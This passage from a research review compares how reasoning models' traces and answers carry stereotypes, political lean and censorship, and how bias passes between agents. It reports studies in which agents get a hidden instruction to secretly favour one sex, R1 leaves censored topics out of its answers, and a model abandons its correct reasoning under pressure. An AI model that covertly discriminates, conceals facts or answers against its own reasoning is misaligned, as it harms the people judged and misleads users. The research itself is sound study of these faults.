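| Qwen3-32B | Reoffending | 2.9% | 6.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Default | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Income | 3.2% | 9.0% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Reoffending | 0.3% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
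| QwQ-32B | Default | 2.5% | 12.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Income | 2.0% | 13.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reoffending | 0.3% | 12.5% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Default | 0.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in a group average. In 344 pairs, Qwen3-32B made the same prediction about reoffending for both versions of the defendant without thinking, but different predictions with thinking. It predicted reoffending for only the White version in 170 of these pairs and for only the Non-White version in 174. An audit comparing group averages would find almost no difference, although race had changed the prediction in all 344 pairs.

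The nearly even split, 170 against 174, also raises doubt about calling this bias, because it shows no systematic tilt. Long reasoning traces may instead be unstable, so that changing any word in the description can change the reasoning. Choosing the most probable token every time doesn't remove this sensitivity. Testing pairs of descriptions that differ only in something irrelevant, such as the order of two facts, would show how much of the 8.6% it accounts for, but Pan and colleagues' design has no such control. A decision that depends on someone's race is unfair to that person either way, but if instability is the cause, a developer would need to fix that rather than a racial bias.

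Some of the results do favor one group over another. Among the pairs where thinking made QwQ's two predictions differ, the model predicted reoffending for only the Non-White version in 269 and for only the White version in 82. R1-Distill showed the same pattern, 116 to 63, although only 1,430 pairs remained because it refused to answer so many of these questions without thinking. On credit, QwQ more often predicted default for only the woman, while R1-Distill more often predicted it for only the man. Thinking can therefore add a stereotype to a model's decisions, but which group it harms depends on the model.

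### Questions whose right answer is "unknown"

Most tests of stereotypes in reasoning models use BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark that DeepSeek also used for R1. Each question names people from two groups and offers a third option, "unknown". That option is correct in the ambiguous version of a question, where the text doesn't contain the answer, and wrong in the unambiguous version, where it does.

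Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning*, compared two models distilled from R1 with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models were more accurate on both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. On ambiguous questions, accuracy rose from 82% to 90% for the Llama pair and from 93% to 95% for the Qwen pair. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning doesn't reduce bias and often amplifies it.

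That conclusion rests on a score that covers only the ambiguous questions on which a model picked one of the two people. The score fell from 0.56 to 0.51 for Llama and rose from 0.34 to 0.51 for Qwen. The paper is inconsistent about whether a high score is good or bad. The formula counts answers that go against the stereotype, which would make a high score good, but the discussion describes a high score as bad.

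The rate of stereotyped answers across all ambiguous questions roughly halved for Llama, from about 10% (0.18 × 0.56) to 5% (0.10 × 0.51). For Qwen, it barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.6%. A model can make far fewer stereotyped errors even when the share of its errors that are stereotyped stays the same, so researchers who report only the rate or only the share can reach opposite conclusions from the same answers.

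The prompt may affect the results as much as the choice of score does. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) tests the same two pairs of models on the same benchmark but reports the opposite result for ambiguous questions. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.9% for Llama and from 98.7% to 91.7% for Qwen. The difference may arise because Wu and colleagues, who had noticed that the models were sensitive to wording, wrote a separate prompt for each reasoning model. Both studies also compare separately trained models, so neither isolates the effect of writing a trace.

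Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, kept the weights the same and changed only the prompt. They gave five models questions about gender from four benchmarks, where the correct answer was always "unknown". Each model answered once directly and once after reasoning in response to the instruction "Let's think step by step." The table shows how often each model chose "unknown" without and with reasoning.

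| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43% → 76% | 22% → 31% | 32% → 40% | 46% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% → 95% | 65% → 79% | 60% → 60% | 69% → 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% → 97% | 95% → 93% | 82% → 75% | 71% → 74% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% → 100% | 97% → 93% | 78% → 69% | 92% → 90% |
| QwQ 32B | 97% → 99% | 85% → 68% | 64% → 64% | 78% → 77% |

Reasoning helped the two models that, without it, had most often guessed a person instead of answering "unknown". The Qwen models already chose "unknown" most of the time, and on several benchmarks they chose it less often with reasoning. QwQ, the only one of the five models with special training in reasoning, also followed the stereotype more on all four benchmarks when it did pick a person. On StereoSet, where the rate of "unknown" didn't change, its stereotype score rose from 0.35 to 0.70, on a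 scale where 1 means that every answer that picks a person follows the stereotype.

BBQ gave the most favourable results for reasoning, but Pearman and colleagues suspect that the models had partly memorised it. After reading the traces, they concluded that some improvements came from familiarity with the dataset. A developer who tested only on BBQ might therefore overestimate how much thinking reduces bias elsewhere.

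Pearman and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. Small classifiers usually predicted from a model's internal activity which type of answer it would choose, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers take this as a sign that the bias remains in the model even when reasoning improves the answer. This is weak evidence, because a model's internal activity should predict its answer whether or not the answer is biased.

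### What goes wrong in a biased trace

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each reasoning step for bias from 0 to 4. They looked closely at questions about age, where the models distilled from R1 did worst. When a distilled model gave a wrong answer that its ordinary counterpart had avoided, its reasoning was longer and its steps more often contained stereotypes. In one example about a bombing, the model reasoned that it lacked the information to choose between a Muslim and a Mormon suspect, but then brought up extremist groups and chose the Muslim. Reasoning that ended in a correct answer also sometimes contained a biased step or two, and in some of these cases the model recognised the stereotype and rejected it.

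In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) examined whether such remarks are the best warning sign. They collected 250,976 traces on BBQ questions from two Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A judge model marked each trace for six behaviours. One was a group assumption, such as supposing that a man is lazy because he is obese. Another was overthinking, which included repeated second-guessing and returning to the same options more than three times.

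The Qwen3 models answered 9.63% of questions wrongly, but only 0.72% of answers were both wrong and in line with the stereotype. Overthinking was the strongest predictor of these biased answers. Group assumptions had no significant effect overall, though they mattered more when the question was ambiguous. Biased answers were most common when a reasoning trace combined overthinking with a group assumption or outside claims about a group. In these cases, up to 30% of answers were biased, over 40 times the overall rate.

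Filtering traces for openly prejudiced language therefore works poorly on its own, because a trace can go back and forth between "unknown" and one of the two people and settle on the stereotyped answer without ever stating a stereotype. Pearman and colleagues saw something similar in their own traces. Explicit bias accompanied some biased answers, but in other cases the model chose at random, contradicted its own reasoning or exploited the grammar of the question.

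This doesn't prove that second-guessing causes bias, because a confusing question could produce both the hesitation and the error. Ramineni and colleagues showed that the length of the trace alone doesn't explain the link, but they never had the models answer directly, so they couldn't test whether stopping early would have improved the answers.

### When reasoning reduces bias

Part of the case that reasoning reduces bias comes from *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (Kabra, Jha and Reddy, 2025). According to Pan and colleagues, the researchers found less stereotyping on standard benchmarks in models trained to reason than in other models. According to Ramineni and colleagues, they also trained smaller models on structured reasoning traces from stronger ones to make the smaller models' answers fairer. This is a form of distillation, and it suggests that training on a teacher's reasoning can make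 a student model less biased as well as more biased.

Their result doesn't conflict with that of Kini and colleagues, who found more stereotyping after such training only when instructions pushed for bias. A standard benchmark is closer to the neutral condition in Kini and colleagues' study.

Ramineni and colleagues also reduced bias without training, using a guided prompt that told the model to rely only on the context and to stay aware of possible bias. For Qwen3-14B, errors on ambiguous questions fell from 1.30% to 0.16%, but errors on unambiguous questions rose from 11.06% to 29.15%, mostly because the model answered "unknown" when the text contained the answer. For example, if a story says that the older of two men couldn't use his phone, "unknown" is an incorrect answer to the question of which man had trouble, even though it avoids a stereotype.

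Another method kept more of the benefit. The model answered each question eight times, a judge discarded traces that showed the warning signs, and the most common remaining answer was used. Compared with a simple majority vote, this filter cut Llama 3 8B's biased answers from 12.36% to 7.36% of questions and raised its accuracy from 72.64% to 77.27%. Generating and judging eight traces per question takes much more compute than ordinary thinking.

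These successes mostly come from questions that allow "I don't know" as an answer. Reasoning can lead a model to notice that the text lacks the information needed, and the benchmark scores "I don't know" as correct in those cases. Pan and colleagues' tasks don't offer that option. The model has to say whether someone will default on a payment, and a longer trace gives it more chances to treat the person's sex as evidence.

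A good result on one task may therefore be a poor guide to performance on the other. GPT-OSS-120B rarely gave stereotyped answers on BBQ. But when Ramineni and colleagues had it predict reoffending for 500 defendants from the COMPAS data, the rate at which it correctly identified future reoffenders differed by 14 percentage points between African American and White defendants. The defendants were real people with different records, so the gap isn't purely an effect of race, but the model's BBQ results didn't predict it.

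### Whether longer reasoning helps

If reasoning corrected bias, more reasoning should correct more of it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number shifts an estimate towards it. Cognitive biases differ from stereotypes and political lean, but the experiment varied the amount of reasoning, which few other experiments have done.

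It used 30 scenarios about management decisions, covering six biases. Each came in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant feature that affects people's choices. Seven models answered each version ten times on a scale with $n$ options. With $\mu_C$ and $\mu_T$ for the average choices on the neutral and altered versions, the score is

$$s = k\,\frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, set so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction typical of people. The size of $s$, ignoring its sign, shows how much the irrelevant feature changed the answer.

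Kraishan requested limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 thinking tokens, but the number of tokens the models used often differed considerably from the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged only 620 at the highest limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero. R1 and a Qwen3 model couldn't turn thinking off and often exceeded the 1,024-token limit. Kraishan analysed the number of tokens actually used because some different limits produced nearly identical amounts of thinking.

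More thinking didn't reliably reduce bias in any model. On average, the reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on bias than their non-thinking counterparts, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. The interval includes zero, so thinking may have made no difference, but any reduction in bias was probably small. For comparison, the non-thinking scores for DeepSeek, OpenAI and Qwen averaged between 0.24 and 0.29. The test can't show the effect of traces much longer than 3,400 tokens, because the models rarely wrote them.

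Anchoring was the only bias that the models reliably showed in the same direction as people. Describing a choice as a gain or a loss (framing) shifted the models' choices in the opposite direction from people's. Telling the models to restate every number before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it, but the reduction was small, averaging 0.015, and fell just short of statistical significance. As with the guided prompt, telling the models what to attend to seems to have helped more than letting them think for longer.

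### Political opinions

Few studies have compared thinking with direct answering on political questions. *Think Again!* (Kour, Nakash and colleagues, 2025) gave ten general-purpose models survey questions on 20 subjects, including immigration, abortion, free speech and religion, but also sport and lifestyle. The models answered in three ways: directly, after an instruction to reason, and after a further instruction to reconsider. The researchers scored each answer from 0 (neutral) to 1 (strong opinion) and counted refusals as neutral.

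Six of the ten models took stronger positions with reasoning, and four took weaker ones. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.45 to 0.64, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The average rose only from 0.53 to 0.56, but the range narrowed as the most neutral models became more opinionated and the most opinionated became less so. Reconsidering the answer changed little. Nine of the ten models were also slightly less consistent with reasoning when they answered the same question repeatedly.

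This score measures how strong the opinions were, whatever their direction. A model that moved from a firm progressive view to an equally firm conservative one would keep the same score, so the results don't show whether reasoning changed the models' political lean. The models also reasoned because they were told to, and a model trained specifically to reason might behave differently.

In the most direct test from 2026, *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, with their built-in thinking mode on and off. The test has 62 propositions and scores respondents from −10 to 10 on two scales, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. The model wrote an answer in its own words, then chose how strongly it agreed or disagreed. The researchers used 300 combinations of instructions,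 answer format and option order for each model in each of six roles: no role, a centrist and four political types.

Thinking moved the average economic position 0.33 points to the left, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.56. It moved the average social position 0.20 points in the libertarian direction, but one of the four models moved in the opposite direction and the interval included zero. Both shifts are small on a 20-point scale. By comparison, telling one of Google's Gemma models to play a supporter of free markets moved its economic score from −2.73 to 6.94.

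Thinking also made the results less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, especially on the social scale, where the typical spread fell by almost half. In Kour and colleagues' survey, reasoning made repeated answers less consistent, but they repeated one prompt, while Debevc and colleagues varied the wording. A user might get much the same political answer from a thinking model however the question is phrased, which would make the model's lean easier to measure but wouldn't reduce it.

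The shift has other possible causes. Debevc and colleagues used the recommended settings for each mode, so randomness and the length limit also differed. The average includes runs in which the model played a political role, so it doesn't only measure how the model answers ordinary users. Both modes also wrote out an answer before choosing an option, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of writing an explanation versus writing none.

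Reasoning can also change how much a model favours an option for its position in a multiple-choice list. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports this effect in four small models choosing between economic options. When the prompt asked for reasoning, the estimated position bias rose from 0.172 to 2.628 for Llama 3.1 and changed direction for Qwen3, from 0.305 to −1.141. If a survey always lists "strongly agree" first, this shift could look like a change of opinion. Debevc and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the order of the options.

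OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 prompts, none of them multiple choice. The prompts cover 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. One neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while a charged one includes the claim that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 thinking graded each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason.

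OpenAI tested GPT-5 instant, which answers quickly, and GPT-5 thinking, which reasons first. It reports that the two showed about 30% less bias than earlier models, but its written results don't give them separate scores. One of the tested models was also the grader, so a direct comparison would need a different grader to rule out favouritism.

For the older models, OpenAI's worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3, a reasoning model, and 0.107 for GPT-4o, which answers directly. The two models were trained differently, so these scores can't show how o3 would have scored if it had answered directly, or GPT-4o if it had thought first. Both GPT-5 versions did better than both older models, so training seems to matter more here than whether the model thinks first.

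The available comparison for censorship is again between separate models. In *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025), R1 had the highest partisanship score of six models, above DeepSeek's chat model, which scored about 0.262. The paper attributes R1's higher score to ready-made nationalistic replies about China, which R1 gave instead of its usual reasoning. A small Llama model trained to reason on R1's text scored about 0.246, slightly below the chat model.

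## Where the answer departs from the reasoning, in one model and between two

When DeepSeek-R1 covers a politically sensitive subject in its reasoning trace but leaves it out of the answer, the censorship happens after the reasoning. In a hand-off, a second model writes the answer from that trace and might restore the missing material. Researchers can see how much the answering stage matters by keeping the trace $z$ fixed and changing the answering model's weights from $\theta$ to $\phi$.

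### Censored topics in R1's traces and answers

Qiu and colleagues took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. Each topic was linked to at least one article that the authorities had suppressed. They also chose 20 baseline topics unrelated to China, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II. In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on each topic.

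Twelve of the 646 sensitive topics (1.9%) produced neither a trace nor an answer. For four of them, the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and for the other eight it returned nothing. For another 72 topics (11.1% of the total, or 11.4% of the 634 that got a reply), the trace contained words from the topic but the answer contained none. Neither problem occurred with any baseline topic.

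Most of the 72 topics involved criticism of the Chinese government or its leaders, or calls for collective action. Topics about specific events lost their topic words more often than topics about general issues. The problem was most common in topics about the legal system, politics and history, and did not occur in those about science, technology, the environment or rural issues.

The error messages come from DeepSeek's service, not from R1's weights. The source of the 72 evasive answers is less clear. Qiu and colleagues tested only the service, so they couldn't separate what the weights produce from what a filter might change. They do, however, cite earlier work that found even more censorship in models distilled from R1.

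### What a count of words can miss

To find the 72 answers, Qiu and colleagues split each topic into words and calculated a relevance score:

$$\text{relevance} = 100 \times \frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the trace}}$$

If all four of a topic's words appear in the trace, an answer that uses one of them scores 25. The researchers counted a score of 0 as censorship.

The score measures vocabulary, which is only loosely related to candour. An evasive answer can score 100 by repeating the topic's name, and a frank one can score 0 if it uses synonyms or refers to "this event". Traces tend to score well on topic words because they often begin by restating the request. If R1 omits a fact from both the trace and the answer, the score doesn't reflect the omission.

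Most of these problems would affect the baseline topics too, and R1 scored significantly higher on those. But all the prompts on sensitive topics mentioned China, while the baseline topics were unrelated to it. The researchers didn't test harmless Chinese subjects, so R1 may handle Chinese subjects differently in general. The baseline set is also small. Even if R1 dropped every topic word from 11.1% of baseline answers, there would be about a one in ten chance that a set of 20 contained no such answer, since $(1 - 0.111)^{20} \approx 0.095$.

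### Giving R1's trace to V3

In their second test, Qiu and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-V3 with R1's trace and compared V3's answer with R1's own. They did this because they believed R1 normally passes its trace to a separate base model, which writes the answer. They called V3's text the "expected response" and treated differences from it as possible signs of filtering.

R1 writes both the trace and the answer, as the thought-injection experiment by Hao and colleagues required. A difference between V3's answer and R1's is therefore a difference between two models, and doesn't show that anything intervened between R1's trace and its answer.

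The comparison still directly tests what happens on political subjects when one model answers from another's reasoning. V3 often included material missing from R1's answers. On the general topics, V3 used "government" more often than R1 in 77 cases and less often in 29. On specific events, V3 used "oversight" more often in 18 cases and less often in 5, and "transparency" appeared only in V3's answer in 52 cases. A developer who has another model answer from R1's traces might therefore pass on less censorship than R1's own answers contain.

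Some of the differences may have more ordinary explanations. V3 received the trace without the original question, so the test compares $p_\theta(a \mid q, z)$ with $p_\phi(a \mid z)$, and both the weights and the prompt differ. V3 may sometimes have commented on the trace instead of answering from it. The words that most often appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's were "comment", "dimension" and "objective", which could easily have come from a plan for an answer. Qiu and colleagues also never had R1 answer twice from the same trace, so they couldn't tell how much two answers from one model would differ by chance.

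The evidence that R1 added propaganda is weaker. On general topics, R1 used "innovation" more often than V3 in 49 cases and less often in 17. Qiu and colleagues note that this and several similar words are among the 500 most common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, but such a list for any newspaper would include many neutral words. "Influence" is also on the list, and R1 used it more than V3 on general topics but less on specific events, so it counts as propaganda in the first group and as suppressed material in the second.

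Qiu and colleagues also gave each pair of answers a similarity score from 0 to 1, based on the words they shared. The formula in the paper gives no weight to words that appear in only one answer, although the software may have used a different version. The results don't match those of the first test:

| Topic group | R1's answers with no topic words | V3's and R1's answers, compared with baseline |
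|---|---|---|
| Politics | Among the most common | No significant difference |
| Legal system | Among the most common | No significant difference |
| History | Among the most common | No significant difference |
| COVID-19 and public health | Some | Significantly less alike |
| Social issues and rights | Some | Significantly less alike |
| Environment and rural issues | None | Significantly less alike |

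The history prompts are the most revealing. About a quarter of them triggered censorship in the first test, yet V3's and R1's answers to them were always fairly similar. Qiu and colleagues suggest that V3 may have a filter or biased training data of its own. If both models avoid the same fact, their answers count as agreeing. The two models come from one company and share a base model, so V3 is a poor standard for an uncensored answer to a Chinese political question. A model from another developer would have been better, ideally tested with and without R1's trace.

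### Wrong answers after correct reasoning

It is easier to identify when an answer departs from the trace if the question has a known answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked Qwen3-32B such questions and then challenged its answers over eight more rounds, with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts and misleading suggestions. In one case, the user asked only "Are you sure?" In its trace, the model went through the options again and settled on C, which was correct, but it then answered D.

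When Qwen first switched from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure, its trace still reached the right answer in 50.7% of cases on general-knowledge questions and 50.0% on academic ones. With thinking off, those figures fell to 12.8% and 14.6%, but the model switched to wrong answers on more than twice as many questions, so thinking made it more resistant to pressure overall.

The percentages depend on a judge model, which read at most 6,000 characters of each trace and might have missed a later change in the conclusion. GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the judge on 86% of the contradictory cases in a sample. Li, Krishnan and Padman also tried regenerating the answer to match the trace's conclusion, but this lowered accuracy on both sets of questions. They attribute the drop to the user's wrong suggestions, which had entered the trace.

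These are factual errors under pressure, and a political lean or a stereotype may behave differently. For stereotypes, *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 types of bias in the reasoning steps and final outputs of five models. The correlation between the two was below 0.6 in most cases. At 0.6, bias in the reasoning would account for 36% of the variation in the bias of the answers.

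*How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) found a similar pattern in code that models wrote for tasks involving people. GPT-5.1 judged whether each trace was biased. In a medical task, 56.1% of biased traces led to biased code. Across all tasks, biased code was much less common after an unbiased trace, but it still occurred. In those cases, the model may have added the bias when it wrote the code, or the trace may have contained a bias that the judge didn't recognise, as the résumé traces did when they discussed only seniority and experience.

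### How a second model uses a trace

*Reasoning that Travels* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the general effect of giving one model's reasoning to another. Three models (the "providers") wrote reasoning traces, and four weaker models (the "receivers") solved the same problems with those traces. The problems came from AIME (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles with multi-part answers).

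Given the complete trace, the receivers nearly matched the providers' accuracy. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. The receivers were far weaker on their own. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, solved 16% of the AIME problems, while the providers solved between 70% and 84%.

To find out how the traces helped, Cheng and colleagues split each one into ten parts and gave the receivers the first part, then the first two, and so on. At each point, a receiver either had to answer immediately or could continue the reasoning first.

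On AIME, receivers that had to answer immediately mostly copied the answer from the trace. In 94.5% of cases, their first correct answer came only after that answer had appeared in the trace. When they could continue reasoning, 88.1% of first correct answers came before that point. They used an approach or some intermediate results from the partial trace and finished the work themselves.

Receivers relied more on their own knowledge on MMLU-Pro. Some did better than others before seeing any of the trace, and 64.4% of the first correct immediate answers came before the trace stated the answer. On ZebraLogic, receivers assembled the answer from partial results. When they first answered correctly, the trace had stated an average of 82.8% of the parts of the answer if they had to answer immediately, but 37.7% if they could continue reasoning.

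A receiver can also follow a trace to a wrong answer. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, gave five models each other's reasoning on 100 medical calculations, after another model had removed any stated answers. Sharing the reasoning raised agreement between models from 25% to 66%, including agreement on wrong answers. One Nvidia model got 14% of the calculations right. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B got 45% right with an empty trace but only 24% with the Nvidia model's traces, so it didn't reliably correct the weaker model's reasoning.

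This matters for a developer who tries to check an answer by giving the same trace to several models. The models may agree because the trace influenced them all. Cheng and colleagues warn that several models given the same trace can settle on the same wrong answer, and a political question may have no correct answer to compare theirs with.

### Questions on which people disagree

Cheng and colleagues used only questions with one right answer, so any conclusion about contested questions is an inference from their results. If a trace on abortion or a tax plan ends with a verdict, a receiver could copy the verdict much as it copies the answer to a mathematical problem. If the trace lists considerations without deciding between them, the receiver has to reach a verdict itself, and its own political lean could determine the result. If the receiver's training already strongly favours one answer,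 it might give that answer with little support from the trace.

Censorship adds a further difficulty because a receiver that copies a conclusion can't restore facts the trace left out. A receiver that uses its own knowledge could add them if it has them and its instructions allow it.

An experiment on disagreement about language supports part of this reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used pairs of sentences that 100 people had each judged. In one set, the task was to say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. People often disagreed, so the researchers could compare a model's probabilities for the three options with the spread of human opinion. They gave seven reasoning models one another's traces and measured how much of the variation in the results came from the trace and how much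 from the model reading it:

| Result | Due to the trace | Due to the receiving model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top choice | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Match with the spread of human opinion | 8.7% | 83.3% |
| Match with the human ranking of the options | 13.1% | 71.1% |

The trace's influence on the top choice came late. Halfway through, it accounted for 4.3% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 65.2% after nine tenths and 99.5% at the end. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because traces usually end with an explicit conclusion. The percentages describe differences in average accuracy between pairs of models, so a receiver doesn't necessarily follow the trace on 99.5% of individual questions.

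If political questions work the same way, the trace would largely determine which position an answer takes, and the receiving model would determine how much weight the answer gives the alternatives. A user could then get a position from one model and a one-sided treatment of the objections from another. Both are forms of political lean, and a test that recorded only the position would miss the receiving model's contribution.

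Moral dilemmas are closer to political disputes. *MoReBench* (2025) used 30 dilemmas for which human experts had written arguments on both sides, each ending in a clear recommendation. The researchers replaced a model's reasoning trace with one of these arguments. When the argument opposed the model's original choice, GPT-OSS-120B changed its choice in 80.7% of cases and R1 in 92.3%. When the argument supported the original choice, they changed it in only 2.0% and 9.6% of cases. A third model, which the paper's text and table name differently, behaved similarly.

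Macar and colleagues' handwritten sentences, by contrast, barely affected decisions about blackmail, perhaps because the model kept reasoning after them and could override them. The experts' arguments replaced the whole trace, so the model only had to write the answer. A developer who wants the second model to correct a slanted trace should probably let it reason further before it answers.

Where the developer puts the text may also matter. In a case study of one question, Hao and colleagues found that R1 treated an inserted instruction as its own decision only when the instruction was in the trace. When the same text was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), R1 attributed it to "the assistant's think section". Qiu and colleagues gave V3 the trace as an ordinary prompt, so V3 may have been freer to depart from it than the receivers in Cheng and colleagues' experiment,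 where the provider's text replaced the receiver's own reasoning.

### Social bias in a pipeline

Developers also connect language models in longer pipelines, where each model, or agent, has a role and passes text to the next. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a bias in one agent reaches the next one's decisions. An explanation agent summarised patterns in data on 395 students, and a prediction agent used the summary to predict whether each student would pass mathematics. In some runs, a hidden instruction told an agent to secretly favour female students in borderline cases.

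Their measure compares predicted failure rates with and without the hidden instruction. With $b$ for a group's rate without it, $r$ for the rate with it, $f$ for the favoured group and $o$ for the other group, the effect is

$$(b_f - r_f) + (r_o - b_o)$$

The table gives the effect in percentage points, grouped by which agent received the instruction. A positive value means the predictions shifted in favour of the intended group.

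| Model used for both agents | Explanation agent only | Prediction agent only | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3.1 | 7.6 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 14.5 | 18.3 | 22.6 |

When only the explanation agent had the instruction, the bias could reach the predictions only through the text that agent wrote. This clearly happened with Gemini 3 and Qwen3.6+. GPT-5.4 showed a smaller effect, 6.6 points with a reported margin of 4.7, while the effects for Claude and DeepSeek were within their margins. When the instruction favoured male students, a biased explanation agent shifted no model's predictions by more than 7 points. Even on the same task, whether a bias passes from the explanation to the predictions depends on the model and on the direction of the bias.

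In a larger pipeline, the researchers added a conventional statistical predictor alongside the prediction agent. When the two agreed, the system used their result, and otherwise a judge agent decided. With a biased prediction agent, this cut the average effect by 74%. But with a biased explanation agent, the average across the five models fell only from 8.3 to 5.7 points, or about 31%. The judge agent also received the explanation, so the bias could affect its decision. A check late in a pipeline may do little if it relies on the same biased text.

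Wu, Jiang and colleagues also conclude that several biased agents together produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. Their figures for the larger pipeline support this for only two of the five models. For Gemini 3, the separate effects added up to 18.8 points, and the combined effect was 36.6. For Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen, the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

An instruction to discriminate makes the source of the bias certain, but it is cruder than a stereotype learned in training. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, instead had agents choose among three people of different ages, genders and races in 70 situations, such as a visa application or an organ transplant. Each agent assigned a probability to each person and explained its reasons, and later agents read the earlier agents' reasons. The researchers measured how unequal the later agents'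 probabilities were relative to the first agent's.

In a network of R1 agents, inequality rose to 1.07 times the first agent's level after one round and 1.20 times after four. With GPT-4o-mini agents, it rose to 1.69 and then 2.04 times. A network that mixed the two models fell in between, at 1.26 and 1.44. Mixing the models therefore didn't prevent the increase, although the networks with R1 had smaller increases.

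Calling all of this bias is questionable, because the agents were told to consider age, race and gender, and the measure treats any strong preference as bias, whatever the reason. Still, in its final choices, a chain of four V3 agents tended to favour younger people, women and Black people. That is evidence that V3 has social leanings of its own, though it doesn't show how V3 treated Chinese politics in Qiu and colleagues' test.

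Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, used benchmarks on which the unbiased answer is "unknown". Four agents answered each question separately, then read one another's answers and explanations and revised their own. The table shows the percentage of BBQ questions that ended without a stereotyped answer, for agents with no assigned social identity:

| Model | One agent | Four, cooperating | Four, debating | Four, competing |
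|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 59.6% | 64.1% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.8% | 39.4% | 43.3% | 38.6% |

Cooperation did not worsen GPT-4.1-mini's results, but the smaller models did worse in every arrangement. When the researchers assigned the GPT-4.1-mini agents to rival social groups and had them compete, the share of conversations free of stereotypes fell to 26.7%, compared with 86.4% for a single agent in that setting. The scoring could explain part of any fall, because a conversation with four agents counts as free of stereotypes only if all four avoid them. Even so, the size of the differences suggests that the agents' instructions matter at least as much as exchanging text does.

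### Political opinions between agents

*Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) simulated political discussions between 50 agents running on a small Llama model. Most agents started with moderate views and could change their position by one step per round on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In some simulations, up to ten agents kept a fixed position of 2 and wrote new arguments for it every round. The table shows how far the other agents had moved towards agreement after ten rounds.

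| Proposal | No fixed agents | Ten fixed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.91 |
| Aggressive climate action | 0.77 | 1.92 |

The minority had a large effect on all four subjects, but on three of them the agents moved well towards agreement even with no fixed agents present. They moved towards both stricter immigration policy and aggressive climate action, which looks more like a general tendency to agree with proposals than a consistent political lean. Reporting only the right-hand column would make this drift look like an effect of the biased agents. The fixed agents' views came from their instructions, and the other agents saw their stated positions as well as their arguments, so the experiment doesn't show how far a subtler lean in the reasoning alone would spread.

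Sharing weights doesn't seem to make one agent more likely to adopt another's politics. In the debates in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral agent was no closer to the Democrat or Republican agent that ran on the same model. But the neutral agent's model did matter. Neutral agents running on Google's Gemma often took a side, and sometimes ended up more extreme than the partisan agents.

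## Training a student on text that contains the bias

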